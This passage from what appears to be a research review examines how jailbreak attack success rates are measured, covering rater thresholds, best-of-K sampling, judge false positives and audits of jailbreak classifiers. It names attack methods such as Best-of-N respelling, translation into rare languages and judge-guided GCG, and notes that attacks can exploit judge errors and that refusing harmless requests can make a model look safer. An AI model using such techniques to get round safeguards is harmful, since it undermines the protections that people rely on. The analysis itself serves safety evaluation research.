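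### Thresholds and the number of raters

Even when everyone makes the same choice, the measured prevalence depends on how many people rate each item. Suppose a well-defended model gives 1,000 responses to harmful requests. Everyone on a large panel would call 900 of them harmless, and a fifth of the panel would call each of the other 100 harmful. If the whole panel rates every response and the threshold is 50%, the attack success rate is zero. If one randomly chosen rater labels each response, about 20 get a harmful label, and the rate is about 2%. With a majority vote of three raters, it is about 1%. If the whole panel rates every response but the threshold is lowered to a fifth of the raters, the rate is 10%.

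None of these figures involves a mistake by a rater. With a single rating per item, the threshold has no effect, because the share of yes answers is either 0% or 100%. A single rating per item estimates the average share of raters who say yes, not the share of items on which most raters say yes. The two are close when few items are contested, but for a rare attribute even a small pool of contested items can account for most of the measured rate.

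In the first version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues simulated decisions to allow or suppress items. Decisions based on a single rating differed from decisions based on the whole population of raters on 30% of items. This figure depends a lot on how contested the items are, and it is best read as a result for heavily contested material, because the researchers drew the split of opinion on each item at random, with every possible split equally likely. For comparison, if the share of raters who say yes is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, a single rater disagrees with the majority on 25% of items. On a dataset where 95% of raters agree about every item, the figure would be 5%.

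### Choosing a judge in simulation

Evaluators usually choose the judge that agrees most with human labels. To test this practice, Guerdan and colleagues simulated 50 judges on 100 items, each made by adding a different amount of noise to the human response sets. They checked how well the chosen judge reproduced the human decisions after thresholding, and how far its prevalence was from the human prevalence.

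The simulation also varied how people and judges resolve a forced choice. A selection effect of 1 means that a rater with several acceptable options picks the positive one as often as chance would, 2 means twice as often, and 0.5 means half as often. On the item above, 55%, 70% and 47.5% of raters would choose yes, respectively.

Every measure of agreement led to a similarly good choice of judge when people and judges leaned in the same direction. But when they leaned in opposite directions, measures that reduce each item to one label, such as the plain agreement rate, led to worse choices. Several judges could tie for the highest agreement while differing in how well they reproduced the thresholded decisions. The best judge could still be identified by comparing the share of human answers that accept each option with the share of judge answers that do.

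An evaluator with only forced-choice data cannot tell which of these situations applies. In that case, the first version of the paper recommends comparing the full distribution of answers rather than the majority label. The two comparisons can favor different judges. If 55% of people say yes to an item, a judge that says yes 95% of the time matches the majority label. A judge that says yes 45% of the time does not, although it is much closer to the human split.

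Random rater error mattered less than selection effects for choosing a judge. The paper's explanation is that error affected only the human side of the comparison, whereas human raters and judges can both have selection effects, and these can point in opposite directions. The simulated judges made no errors by design, so this result may not carry over to real ones. Rater error did affect human prevalence estimates when it was skewed towards one label. Without that skew, even a 40% error rate had a limited effect on the estimates.

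Evaluators also chose judges poorly when they had only one to three ratings per item, whichever measure they used. One rating per item on a fully specified task led to as good a choice as three per item on an underspecified one.

### Eleven tasks with assumed response sets

The final version of the paper (NeurIPS 2025) uses human ratings from eleven real tasks and nine commercial language models as judges. One task concerns toxicity in online comments from the Civil Comments dataset, three concern logical or causal links between sentences, four concern the quality of news summaries, one concerns whether an article supports a sentence, and two concern the quality of chat replies. Each item has between 3 and 100 human ratings, depending on the task. Guerdan and colleagues report that the standard approach, which relies on forced-choice ratings, selected judges that performed up to 31% worse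 than those selected with response-set ratings.

The human response sets behind this figure are assumed, because the datasets contain only forced-choice answers. The researchers reconstructed the sets with a parameter, β, which is the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They repeated the analysis with different values of β, including 0 and 0.3. They needed fewer assumptions for the judges, because they could give each model both kinds of form. How often the judges accepted a positive label they had not chosen varied a lot between models and between tasks.

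The effect of β on the human labels has a simple interpretation. On a yes-or-no form, if a share x of raters choose yes, the reconstructed share who accept yes is x + (1 − x) × β. This reaches a threshold t when

x ≥ (t − β) / (1 − β).

With t at 50% and β at 0.3, an item becomes positive once 29% of raters choose yes. Assuming a higher β therefore changes the human labels in the same way as lowering the threshold on the forced-choice answers. This means readers can interpret the results without assuming anything about hidden response sets. The judge that best matches majority labels may be a poor choice for someone who wants to act when 29% of raters choose yes.

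The formula also explains the paper's finding that forced-choice ratings underestimate toxicity. Everyone who chooses "toxic" also accepts it, so without rater error the share who accept it is at least as large as the share who choose it. The finding therefore follows from using acceptance as the standard. Forced-choice ratings would underestimate "not toxic" in the same way. On the item with the 40/30/30 split, for example, 70% of raters accept yes and 60% accept no.

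### The Civil Comments case

The first version of the paper covers the toxicity task in more detail, with five judges and 200 comments. The researchers took equal numbers of comments that about 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of annotators had called toxic. They measured how often each judge's decision at a 50% threshold matched the human one, for different assumed values of β. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the highest agreement on majority labels.

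| Assumed β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

The change in the better judge between β = 0.2 and β = 0.3 is weak evidence that Mistral Small is good at detecting toxicity. Its labels are the same in every row. Only the assumed human labels change, and a higher β can only turn them from "not toxic" to "toxic". For Mistral Small's match rate to rise from 6% to 100%, the human labels must have switched for about 94% of the comments, and Mistral Small must have labeled all of those comments toxic. A judge that flagged every comment would have scored about the same.

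The same figures imply that the human toxicity rate in this sample was at most about 6% with β = 0 and at least about 94% with β = 0.4. Guerdan and colleagues highlight that raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated prevalence, but from such a low base that adds at most about 6 percentage points. A random sample of comments would probably be much less sensitive to β, because this one contained many comments close to the threshold and none that nearly everyone found toxic.

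The value of β among human raters is unknown. To argue that 0.3 is plausible, the researchers point to the values they measured for the LLM judges, including 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 0.44 for Mistral Small. The other three judges had values between 0.04 and 0.11. How models fill in a form is indirect evidence of how people do, and Mistral Small, which had the highest value, also flagged almost everything. The theorem and the arithmetic of the 40/30/30 item don't depend on β, but the size of the effect on real data does.

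### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add an option for raters who find both labels reasonable, such as "maybe" for a yes-or-no question or "tie" for a comparison. Each of the three response sets then has its own answer, so the task is fully specified and the results show the 40/30/30 split directly. The evaluator still has to decide how to count the middle group, but can report the rate both ways. The extra option is only useful if the dataset records it separately. In the study's Civil Comments data, "hard to say" and "not toxic" were a single category.

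Another remedy is to ask for response sets directly, by instructing raters to select every label that could reasonably apply. This requires no more model calls than a forced-choice prompt. For human raters, it may be easier than forced choice when there are two or three options, and slower when there are many.

A team that has a large set of forced-choice labels can collect both kinds of rating on a subsample and use the pairs to estimate β. Guerdan and colleagues tested this with 200 pairs, one per item, and found that it worked well, although the underlying datasets contain no real response-set ratings to check it against. An estimate from so few pairs is fairly rough. If 100 of the 200 raters choose no, and 30 of those also accept yes, the 95% interval for β runs from about 0.21 to 0.39. A 50% threshold on acceptance then corresponds to a threshold on the forced-choice answers of anywhere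 from 37% down to 18%. The method also assumes that β is the same for every item, which seems doubtful when some items are much more ambiguous than others.

### Can a written policy settle the matter?

Someone measuring an attack success rate may want to know whether a response breaks a particular policy, rather than which labels raters in general find reasonable. A detailed policy or an expert's ruling can give one answer to that question. This is the oracle criterion that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. If the policy gives an answer for every case, the task is fully specified and forced choice loses nothing. This objection seems right for much of safety testing, and it is compatible with the paper's advice to specify rating tasks fully where possible.

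A policy can remove vagueness by defining its terms. It cannot supply missing context, but it can include a rule for doubtful cases. Under "flag the response if any reasonable reading is harmful", everyone in the middle group of the 40/30/30 item would choose yes. Under "flag it only if every reasonable reading is harmful", they would all choose no. Either rule gives a well-defined true rate, as long as the judge's prompt contains the same rule. If the raters and the judge follow different rules, the difference will look like judge bias.

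Another weakness of expert adjudication is that when only one person does it, the labels don't show how many cases were close. For example, the human ASR of 4.6% from Wan and colleagues rests on 48 successes marked by one annotator. Suppose there were ten borderline cases on each side. A stricter annotator who rejected the ten borderline successes would have lowered the rate to 3.7%, and a more inclusive one who instead accepted the ten borderline failures would have raised it to 5.6%. Either change is about one percentage point, and the four judges compared with these labels had biases of only 1 to 2 points. If the annotator had marked borderline cases while labelling, readers could see how much of each judge's measured bias depends on them.

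## What published attack success rates count as success

Two attack success rates can differ because researchers counted different things, even if no judge made a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues re-analysed several well-cited jailbreak studies from 2023 and 2024, and argue that many of the comparisons do not support the conclusions drawn from them. Although the models in those studies, such as Llama 2 and Claude 3, are long out of date and their rates are a poor guide to current systems, researchers still count successes in the same ways.

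### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing two ASRs. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities the ASRs estimate can be meaningfully compared. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. Measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately measure its own quantity. The earlier example, in which two systems with the same true ASR had measured ASRs of 46% and 60%, fails this condition.

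An ASR is usually a share of goals (harmful requests) rather than of attacks, and researchers may make hundreds of attempts at each goal. The ASR therefore depends partly on the rule for turning those attempts into one verdict per goal, and both the rule and its name vary between studies. Two of the studies that Chouldechova and colleagues cite report a "Top-1" ASR. In one, a goal counts as achieved if any of the attack prompts works on it. In the other, the ASR is the share of goals achieved with the single prompt template that works on the most goals. If one template works on half the goals and another works on the other half, the first rule gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

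*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) summarises the re-analysis as showing that studies rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison. It also objects that this diagnosis is qualitative and does not measure how much evidence is missing. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* and also blame small datasets.

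### One attempt or the best of many

A one-shot ASR is the share of goals for which a single response is a success. A best-of-K ASR is the share for which at least one of K responses is. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability t, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − t)^K.

With t at 1%, this is about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392.

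In 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues compared GCG with their own method, Generation Exploitation, which samples many responses under different text-generation settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation produced 392 responses per goal, 8 under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked one to send to the judge. GCG ran for 500 optimisation steps and then produced one response. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two ASRs estimate different quantities and cannot show which method is more effective. A fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked, but their re-analysis does not establish which method would do better on that test.

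To test how much the repeated sampling mattered, they also drew 49 responses in each of the 49 settings to each of the 100 requests from the original study. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are), while the best-of-49 ASR rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more requests had a chance slightly above zero, and 49 attempts turn a small chance into a likely success. On the smaller 7B model, the one-shot ASR also rose with temperature.

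Two sets of requests can have the same one-shot ASR but very different best-of-49 ASRs. If 20% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the one-shot and best-of-49 ASRs are both 20%. If every request instead succeeds on 20% of attempts, the one-shot ASR is still 20%, but the best-of-49 ASR is above 99.9%.

Simply repeating a request can work nearly as well as an elaborate attack. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) allowed 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request, but sent the unmodified requests only once as a baseline. The baseline ASR on Llama 2 7B Chat was 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and the best-of-50 ASR was 83%. The best attack in the original study reached 88%, and many of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable.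 Still, researchers who propose a new attack need to show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

Some attacks clearly work better than resending the same request. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of each request. With 500 attempts, their ASR on GPT-4o was 56%, 22 times the rate from resending the original request. Best-of-K is also the right measure for an attacker who can keep trying. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR rose from 0.6% with one unaltered request per goal to 41% with 100 altered requests and 78% with 10,000.

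The ranking of two attacks can depend on K. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini ranked below another at one attempt and above it at 15. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a larger reversal on the small model Vicuna 7B. An attack that rewrites the request over several rounds had an ASR of 64% with up to 25 responses per goal, while an attack called DeepInception had 32% with one response. When both were allowed up to five responses, DeepInception had 66% and the rewriting attack had 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

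### How repetition multiplies judge errors

Chouldechova and colleagues assume a perfect judge in their argument about counting. With a real judge, repetition multiplies false positives as well as successes. Suppose a model never complies with a harmful request, so that every flag is an error. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of responses, independently of one another, then

reported best-of-K ASR = 1 − (1 − f)^K.

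If the true ASR is zero and f is 0.5%, the reported ASR is about 39% after 100 attempts and 99% after 1,000. To keep the reported ASR below 1% after 100 attempts, f must be no more than about 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 human-labelled harmless responses, ten times as many as for the 0.1% considered earlier.

Missed successes distort best-of-N ASR less than false positives do, because an attack that keeps succeeding gives the judge more chances to detect it. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of real success, so the true best-of-100 ASR is 63%. A judge that misses a tenth of successes and makes no false positives reports about 60%. If the same judge also wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses, it reports about 75%.

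The assumption of independence matters a lot. Some requests lead to responses that the judge tends to misread, and others do not. False positives then pile up on the same few goals, and a goal counts as a success only once, however many of its responses the judge flags. Feng and colleagues have a formula for attack success that applies equally well to these errors. They let the chance of success vary between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If f varies in this way, with parameters u and v and an average of u / (u + v), the reported best-of-K ASR for a model that never complies is

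1 − [v / (u + v)] × [(v + 1) / (u + v + 1)] × … × [(v + K − 1) / (u + v + K − 1)].

In every row of the table below, the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of responses on average.

| Chance of a false positive | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% for every goal | 0.5% | 39% | 99% |
| Varies between goals (u = 0.5, v = 99.5) | 0.5% | 29% | 70% |
| 10% for one goal in 20, zero for the rest | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
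| 100% for one goal in 200, zero for the rest | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

To determine which row applies, researchers need human labels for several responses to each goal, because they cannot tell from a judge's published false positive rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that picks one response from many, rather than the judge's verdicts on single responses.

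Errors can also grow faster than in the first row when an attack uses a judge's scores to decide which prompt to refine next, because later attempts drift towards whatever the judge flags, including what it flags by mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that a reported rise in attack success may simply reflect an attack exploiting the judge's false positives.

Results on Claude 2.1 may include some of this accumulation. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, reported an ASR of 14% after one attempt, 64% after 10 and 100% after 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. Their judges often misread this model's safe responses. In the paper's examples, Claude 2.1 recited a numbered list of steps with nothing filled in, and GPT-4 gave the list the top score for harm. The published rates do not show how much of the rise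 from 14% to 100% came from responses like these.

One remedy is to ask the judge about the same response several times. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every verdict is "harmful". If the judge's 0.5% false positive rate is pure chance, requiring two "harmful" verdicts out of two lowers it to 0.0025%, and the reported ASR after 100 attempts falls from 39% to about 0.25%. The rule doesn't remove errors the judge makes consistently. It also discards some real successes, since a harmful response that the judge flags 90% of the time gets five "harmful" verdicts out of five only 59% of the time.

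Hughes and colleagues instead read every flagged response. They report false positive rates for text attacks from 1% on GPT-4o to 43% on a Llama 3 model with an added defence. Because they reviewed only flagged responses, these rates are presumably the share of flags that were wrong, or one minus precision. Reviewing flags removes false successes but can create false failures, because the search stops at the first flag. If a person rejects that response, the goal counts as a failure even though a later attempt might have worked. Hughes and colleagues say this is why some of their curves flatten at large K.

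### When a different judge changes the conclusion

Chouldechova and colleagues also collect cases in which the choice of judge changed a study's result. In one, from the Andriushchenko study, GPT-4 and a rule-based judge that looks for refusal phrases both scored the same attack on two Claude models.

| | GPT-4 judge | Rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 40% |

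Haiku looks more vulnerable when GPT-4 judges success, and Sonnet looks more vulnerable when the rule is used instead. This reversal is fairly weak evidence because it appears in only one of four variants of the attack, and Sonnet's lead under the rule, 20 successes to 12 with 50 requests per model, could be chance.

The disagreement about Haiku alone is more reliable. GPT-4 counted 32 successes and the rule-based judge counted 12, so at least 20 of GPT-4's successes must have contained a refusal phrase. These may have been harmful answers with an apology attached, or refusals that GPT-4 misclassified. The choice of judge matters less when an attack nearly always works. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scored their strongest attacks with four judges, every judge gave an ASR between 86% and 100% on each of ten models.

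*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an ASR of zero on every model for one persuasion attack under string matching, while the paper's own judge, BabyBLUE, gives up to 43% on OpenAI's GPT models. The zeros are hard to believe because they would require every response from more than 20 models to contain a refusal phrase. The same string matching gave ASRs of 65% to 86% for several other attacks on GPT-4. Missing data or a processing error seems more likely than a real difference between the judges.

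Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests each. They scored the results with keyword matching, with a classifier released by Huang and colleagues, and with Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives averages over the three models for three of the attacks.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
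| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Of the eight attacks, translation ranks first under keyword matching and the classifier but last under Qwen3. No judge is the strictest for every attack, since the classifier gives a far higher success rate than Qwen3 for translation but a far lower one for DeepInception. The researchers then read 50 of Vicuna's responses to the translation attack, one per request. In 31, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, which can be enough to count as a success under keyword matching.

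Even without human labels, a disagreement between two judges sets a minimum on the larger of their errors. If both score the same goals and their biases are measured against the same human reference, those biases differ by exactly the gap between their reported rates, so at least one judge is wrong by half the gap or more. For the translation attack, the gap is 93.3 points, so keyword matching or Qwen3 has a bias of at least 46 points, but the gap alone doesn't show which.

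Nguyen and colleagues also sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. With one response per request, all three judges gave an ASR of zero. With 100 responses per request, keyword matching gave 100%, the classifier 80% and Qwen3 50%, while one author's informal reading gave about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues used the same classifier when they got 83% from plain repetition. Their requests and temperature were different, so we can't use these figures to correct the 83%. But human raters would probably have reported a rate much lower than 83% and well above zero.

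### Requests labelled harmful that are not

A benchmark can also inflate an ASR by including requests that are not harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that AI companies' policies restrict. When they sent the requests without any attack, between 31% and 52% succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories the share reached 80% to 94%. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were fine to answer. One request in the Adult Content category, for example, is for tips on using adult dating apps.

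Chu and colleagues presented ASRs above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in this category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests ask whether the model can do something, such as generate policy proposals for a candidate, rather than telling it to. Llama 3 replied to that example by asking for more details, and it refused the one clear violation.

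The audit covers only one category in depth, and reviewers could easily disagree about the seven of ten cases that are borderline. Still, a more accurate judge of compliance would not solve the problem. If a quarter of a benchmark's requests are harmless, a model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one has an ASR of 25%. A model that also refuses the harmless ones has an ASR of 0% and looks safer, although it is only less helpful. The plain-repetition ASR of 83% comes from the same 160 requests, so it partly measures willingness to answer questions that may be harmless.

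Comparisons between categories have a related weakness, because a higher ASR for adult content than for crime may mean only that the benchmark's requests about adult content are milder. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that such comparisons make sense if the requests are representative of what users of a deployed system send.

### What re-analysis cannot settle

What the original researchers saved limits any re-analysis. With a log of every response, anyone can recalculate the one-shot ASR, plot the best-of-K ASR for each K up to the number of attempts, or score the responses with a new judge. Published studies often lack such logs. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing data were not detailed enough.

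Even complete logs, and forecasts made from them, give only reported rates. Feng and colleagues use 100 attempts to predict the ASR at 1,000, but they treat the judge as part of the attack, so they predict how often the judge will flag something.

Estimating the true rate takes new human labels and a definition of success for the labellers to apply. Mu counts a response as a success even if people labelled it "partially successful". Hughes and colleagues accept an incomplete answer if it contains relevant information. Under a stricter definition, the true rate for the same responses would be lower.

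Mei and colleagues had experts label 200 responses, of which they judged 90 to be successes. The HarmBench classifier flagged 110, overestimating the ASR by 10 points, and BabyBLUE flagged 79, underestimating it by 5.5 points. Without the expert labels, comparing these two totals could suggest that BabyBLUE had removed 31 false positives and arrived at the right count. String matching came closest to the expert total, with 95 flags, but it was wrong about 105 of the 200 responses.

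## Jailbreak judges checked against human labels

Two audits from 2026 compared jailbreak judges with human labels on more responses than the 200 that Mei and colleagues gave to experts. Both tested the HarmBench classifier. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that it agreed with human labels on 90% of responses, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported accuracy as low as 45% for one kind of attack. Since the classifier was the same, the difference must come from the responses, the human labels or both.

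### Four judges on the HarmBench validation set

Gao took 596 responses from the set that Mazeika and colleagues built to validate their classifier. Three annotators had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label as the human reference. Gao ran the classifier and three small chat models from 2024 on these responses, and used a short prompt to ask the chat models whether each response complied with the request by providing harmful content.

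Gao gives precision and sensitivity rather than attack success rates, but dividing sensitivity by precision gives the ratio of the reported ASR to the true one. Phi-3.5-mini correctly identified 175 successes with a sensitivity of 64.8%, so people must have marked about 270 of the 596 responses as harmful, which makes the true ASR on this set about 45%.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Reported / true | Reported ASR |
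|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 1.17 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.19 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.07 | 3% |

The judge with the highest precision (94%) gives an attack success rate less than a fifth of the true one. Qwen2.5-3B's labels matched human labels on 57% of responses, barely more than the 55% a judge would get by never flagging anything.

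The evidence is thin for Gao's general conclusion that dedicated classifiers overestimate ASRs and prompted chat models underestimate them. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, both prompted chat models, overestimated the rate on the JailbreakBench examples. Gao did not tune the prompt and says that its wording may explain part of the low sensitivity. The comparison also favours the classifier, because Mazeika and colleagues wrote the labelling criteria for this set and put them in the classifier's prompt. When Mu ran the StrongREJECT rubric on a 27-billion-parameter chat model, the model's labels matched human labels on 89.5% of 400 responses, compared with 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier.

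The classifier's score varies slightly even on its own benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues counted 41 errors on about 600 responses, while Gao's figures imply 59. Gao ran a compressed copy of the classifier, but it matched the stored predictions on 98.7% of items, so compression can explain at most eight of the 18 extra errors. The rest probably come from differences in the labels or in the items included.

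### An audit of responses already flagged

*Coin Flip* used 100 HarmBench requests to attack four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. It used five methods, including GCG and Best-of-N, which were mentioned earlier. Of the other three, direct prompting samples many answers to the plain request, PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, and GCG-REINFORCE is a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search.

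These attacks produce too many responses for people to read, so the researchers first scored every response from 0 to 1 with a small model released with StrongREJECT. People labelled only the 6,642 responses that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these, and hired labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the other 4,272. Labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or above counted as harmful.

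People labeled 1,437 of the responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The March 2026 preprint swaps the matching percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are more reliable than the percentages because the preprint also reports that the number of responses falls from level 1 through level 5. Levels 1 and 2 must therefore hold at least 40% of the responses, so the harmless share can't be 22%.

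So the StrongREJECT scorer, used as the filter, had a precision of about 22% on these runs. The scorer may be better than this figure suggests, because a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would have about the same precision if 0.6% of responses were truly harmful.

The researchers then tested four other judges on the flagged responses: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. They measured accuracy on a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of model and attack. Average accuracy was between 53% and 57% (the text and a figure caption disagree). The researchers conclude that judges do only slightly better than chance in adversarial evaluations, and the abstract of the ICML 2026 conference version still describes performance as often near chance.

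### What "near chance" measures

On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus one, and an accuracy of 57% means a J of 0.14. This J applies only to responses that another judge had already flagged, and that filter can make a judge look much worse than it is over all outputs. If the J were 0.14 over all the responses to an attack, the judges would be close to useless for ranking models.

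As an invented example, suppose an attack yields 10,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful, 800 are harmless but look a bit like compliance, and 9,000 are plain refusals. Two judges each flag 90% of the harmful responses, 80% of the harmless ones that look like compliance, and none of the refusals. Their errors are independent within each group.

| Second judge, tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
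|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 responses | 90% | 93.5% | 92% |
| The 820 responses the first judge flagged | 90% | 20% | 55% |

The first judge flags 180 harmful responses and 640 lookalikes, a precision of 22%, as in the real audit. Because this flagged set contains no refusals, recognising them no longer raises the second judge's score. Its balanced accuracy falls from 92% to 55%, although it treats each kind of response as before.

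*Coin Flip* also tests whether a better cutoff would help, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. With values this low, no cutoff would make the judge accurate. The AUROC doesn't depend on how many harmful and harmless responses the test contains, so balancing them can't explain the low values, but it does depend on the filter. In the invented example, a score that separated refusals from everything else and was otherwise random would have an AUROC of 0.96 over all the responses and 0.5 over the flagged ones.

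The judges can still be poor at estimating ASR. In the same example, the second judge is 93% accurate but gives an ASR of 8.2% when the true rate is 2%. The audit is decent evidence that judges have trouble telling real successes from failures that resemble them, though not that they get half of all responses wrong. Those cases inflate an ASR when successes are rare.

The filter also hides missed successes, because nobody read a harmful response if the StrongREJECT scorer gave it a low score. Best-of-N made as many as 10,000 attempts per request, so with 100 requests and four models, millions of responses could have gone unread. If one in a thousand were harmful, each million unread responses would contain 1,000 successes, compared with the 1,437 that people found. The researchers sensibly used the filter to avoid spending most of the budget on obvious refusals, but as a result their labels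 show how often flags are wrong and little about how many successes the filter judge missed.

Labelling some unflagged responses avoids this gap. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) validated its judge on 600 responses. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the attacks often broke, the team drew 400 in total, balanced between those the judge had marked as jailbroken and those it had not. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which the attacks rarely broke, it drew 100 each at random from all responses. False positives were rare and localized. This result calls for some caution because the team reviewed every disagreement between the judge and the labellers, which can raise the measured agreement but cannot lower it. A random sample of 100 is also too small to reliably detect rare misses, since finding none is still compatible with missed successes in up to about 3% of responses.

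In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the automated labels instead undercounted successful attacks. One annotator, who did not see those labels, read 618 responses and counted 494 successful attacks, compared with 402 in the automated labels. Precision was 0.85 and sensitivity 0.69, so the automated rate was 0.81 times the human one. This sample, too, consisted mostly of hard cases: 341 responses on which the main judge gave inconsistent verdicts across five runs, and 197 on which it abstained. The ratio therefore applies only to this sample, not to the whole study.

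### Why one classifier gets such different marks

Enough people have tested the HarmBench classifier that we can compare its errors across labelled sets. The false positive rates below are calculated from published counts or averages.

| Labelled set | Harmful by human label | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues: one attack, two Llama models | 5% | 0.6% |
| Souly and colleagues: 17 attacks, four models | 24% | about 4% |
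| Mu: five attacks, four models | 53% | about 9% |
| Gao: HarmBench validation set | 45% | 16% |

Souly and colleagues count any human score above zero as "harmful", so their row uses a looser standard than the others. Even allowing for this, the false positive rate varies by a factor of more than 20. Sensitivity also ranges from 56% on Wan and colleagues' responses to 97% on Gao's.

The error rates from Gao's set give the wrong direction of bias for the responses of Wan and colleagues. With those error rates and the true ASR of 4.6%, the misclassification formula predicts that the classifier would report an ASR of about 20%, but it reported 3.2%.

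The likely reason is that some harmless responses are harder to recognise than others. A well-defended model typically answers a failed attack with a plain refusal, which almost any judge classifies correctly. A set built to test a classifier presumably contains more half-answers and digressions. The *Coin Flip* sample is an extreme case, because the StrongREJECT scorer had already removed the responses that were easy for it to classify as harmless. The two judges are also related, because Souly and colleagues trained the StrongREJECT scorer on about 15,000 responses, of which 11,000 came from Mazeika and colleagues, though with different labels.

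Removing refusals alone doesn't bring judges down to chance. The 330 responses on which Mu tested JailbreakBench's prompt include no refusals, and their share of successes is almost the same as in the *Coin Flip* labels. The StrongREJECT rubric was 93% accurate on this set, with a balanced accuracy of about 92%, calculated from the published figures. Selecting responses by another judge's flags makes a much harder test, because it concentrates the mistakes that judges share.

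The human labels could also account for some of the gap, but random errors and strict labelling don't explain much of it. The researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-not decisions. Random label errors at that rate would only lower a true accuracy of 90% to a measured 86%, far above 55%. The labellers' instructions weren't especially strict either. They counted partial compliance as harmful, whereas the HarmBench criteria exclude vague or very short answers, and a broader human definition of harm should make a judge's flags look more accurate. The boundary between levels 2 and 3, which separates harmless from harmful, is a more plausible problem because both descriptions cover responses with incomplete information. Labellers who consistently put such responses at level 2 would create many false positives, and the researchers who wrote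 the scale might not notice this when checking the labels.

### Differences between attacks, target models and topics

*Coin Flip* found that a judge's accuracy changed with the attack, the target model and the topic, and that these effects depended on one another. For direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% accurate on Gemma 3 27B's. Direct prompting was among the hardest methods to judge on Llama but considerably easier to judge on Gemma. Averaged over judges and attacks, smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge.

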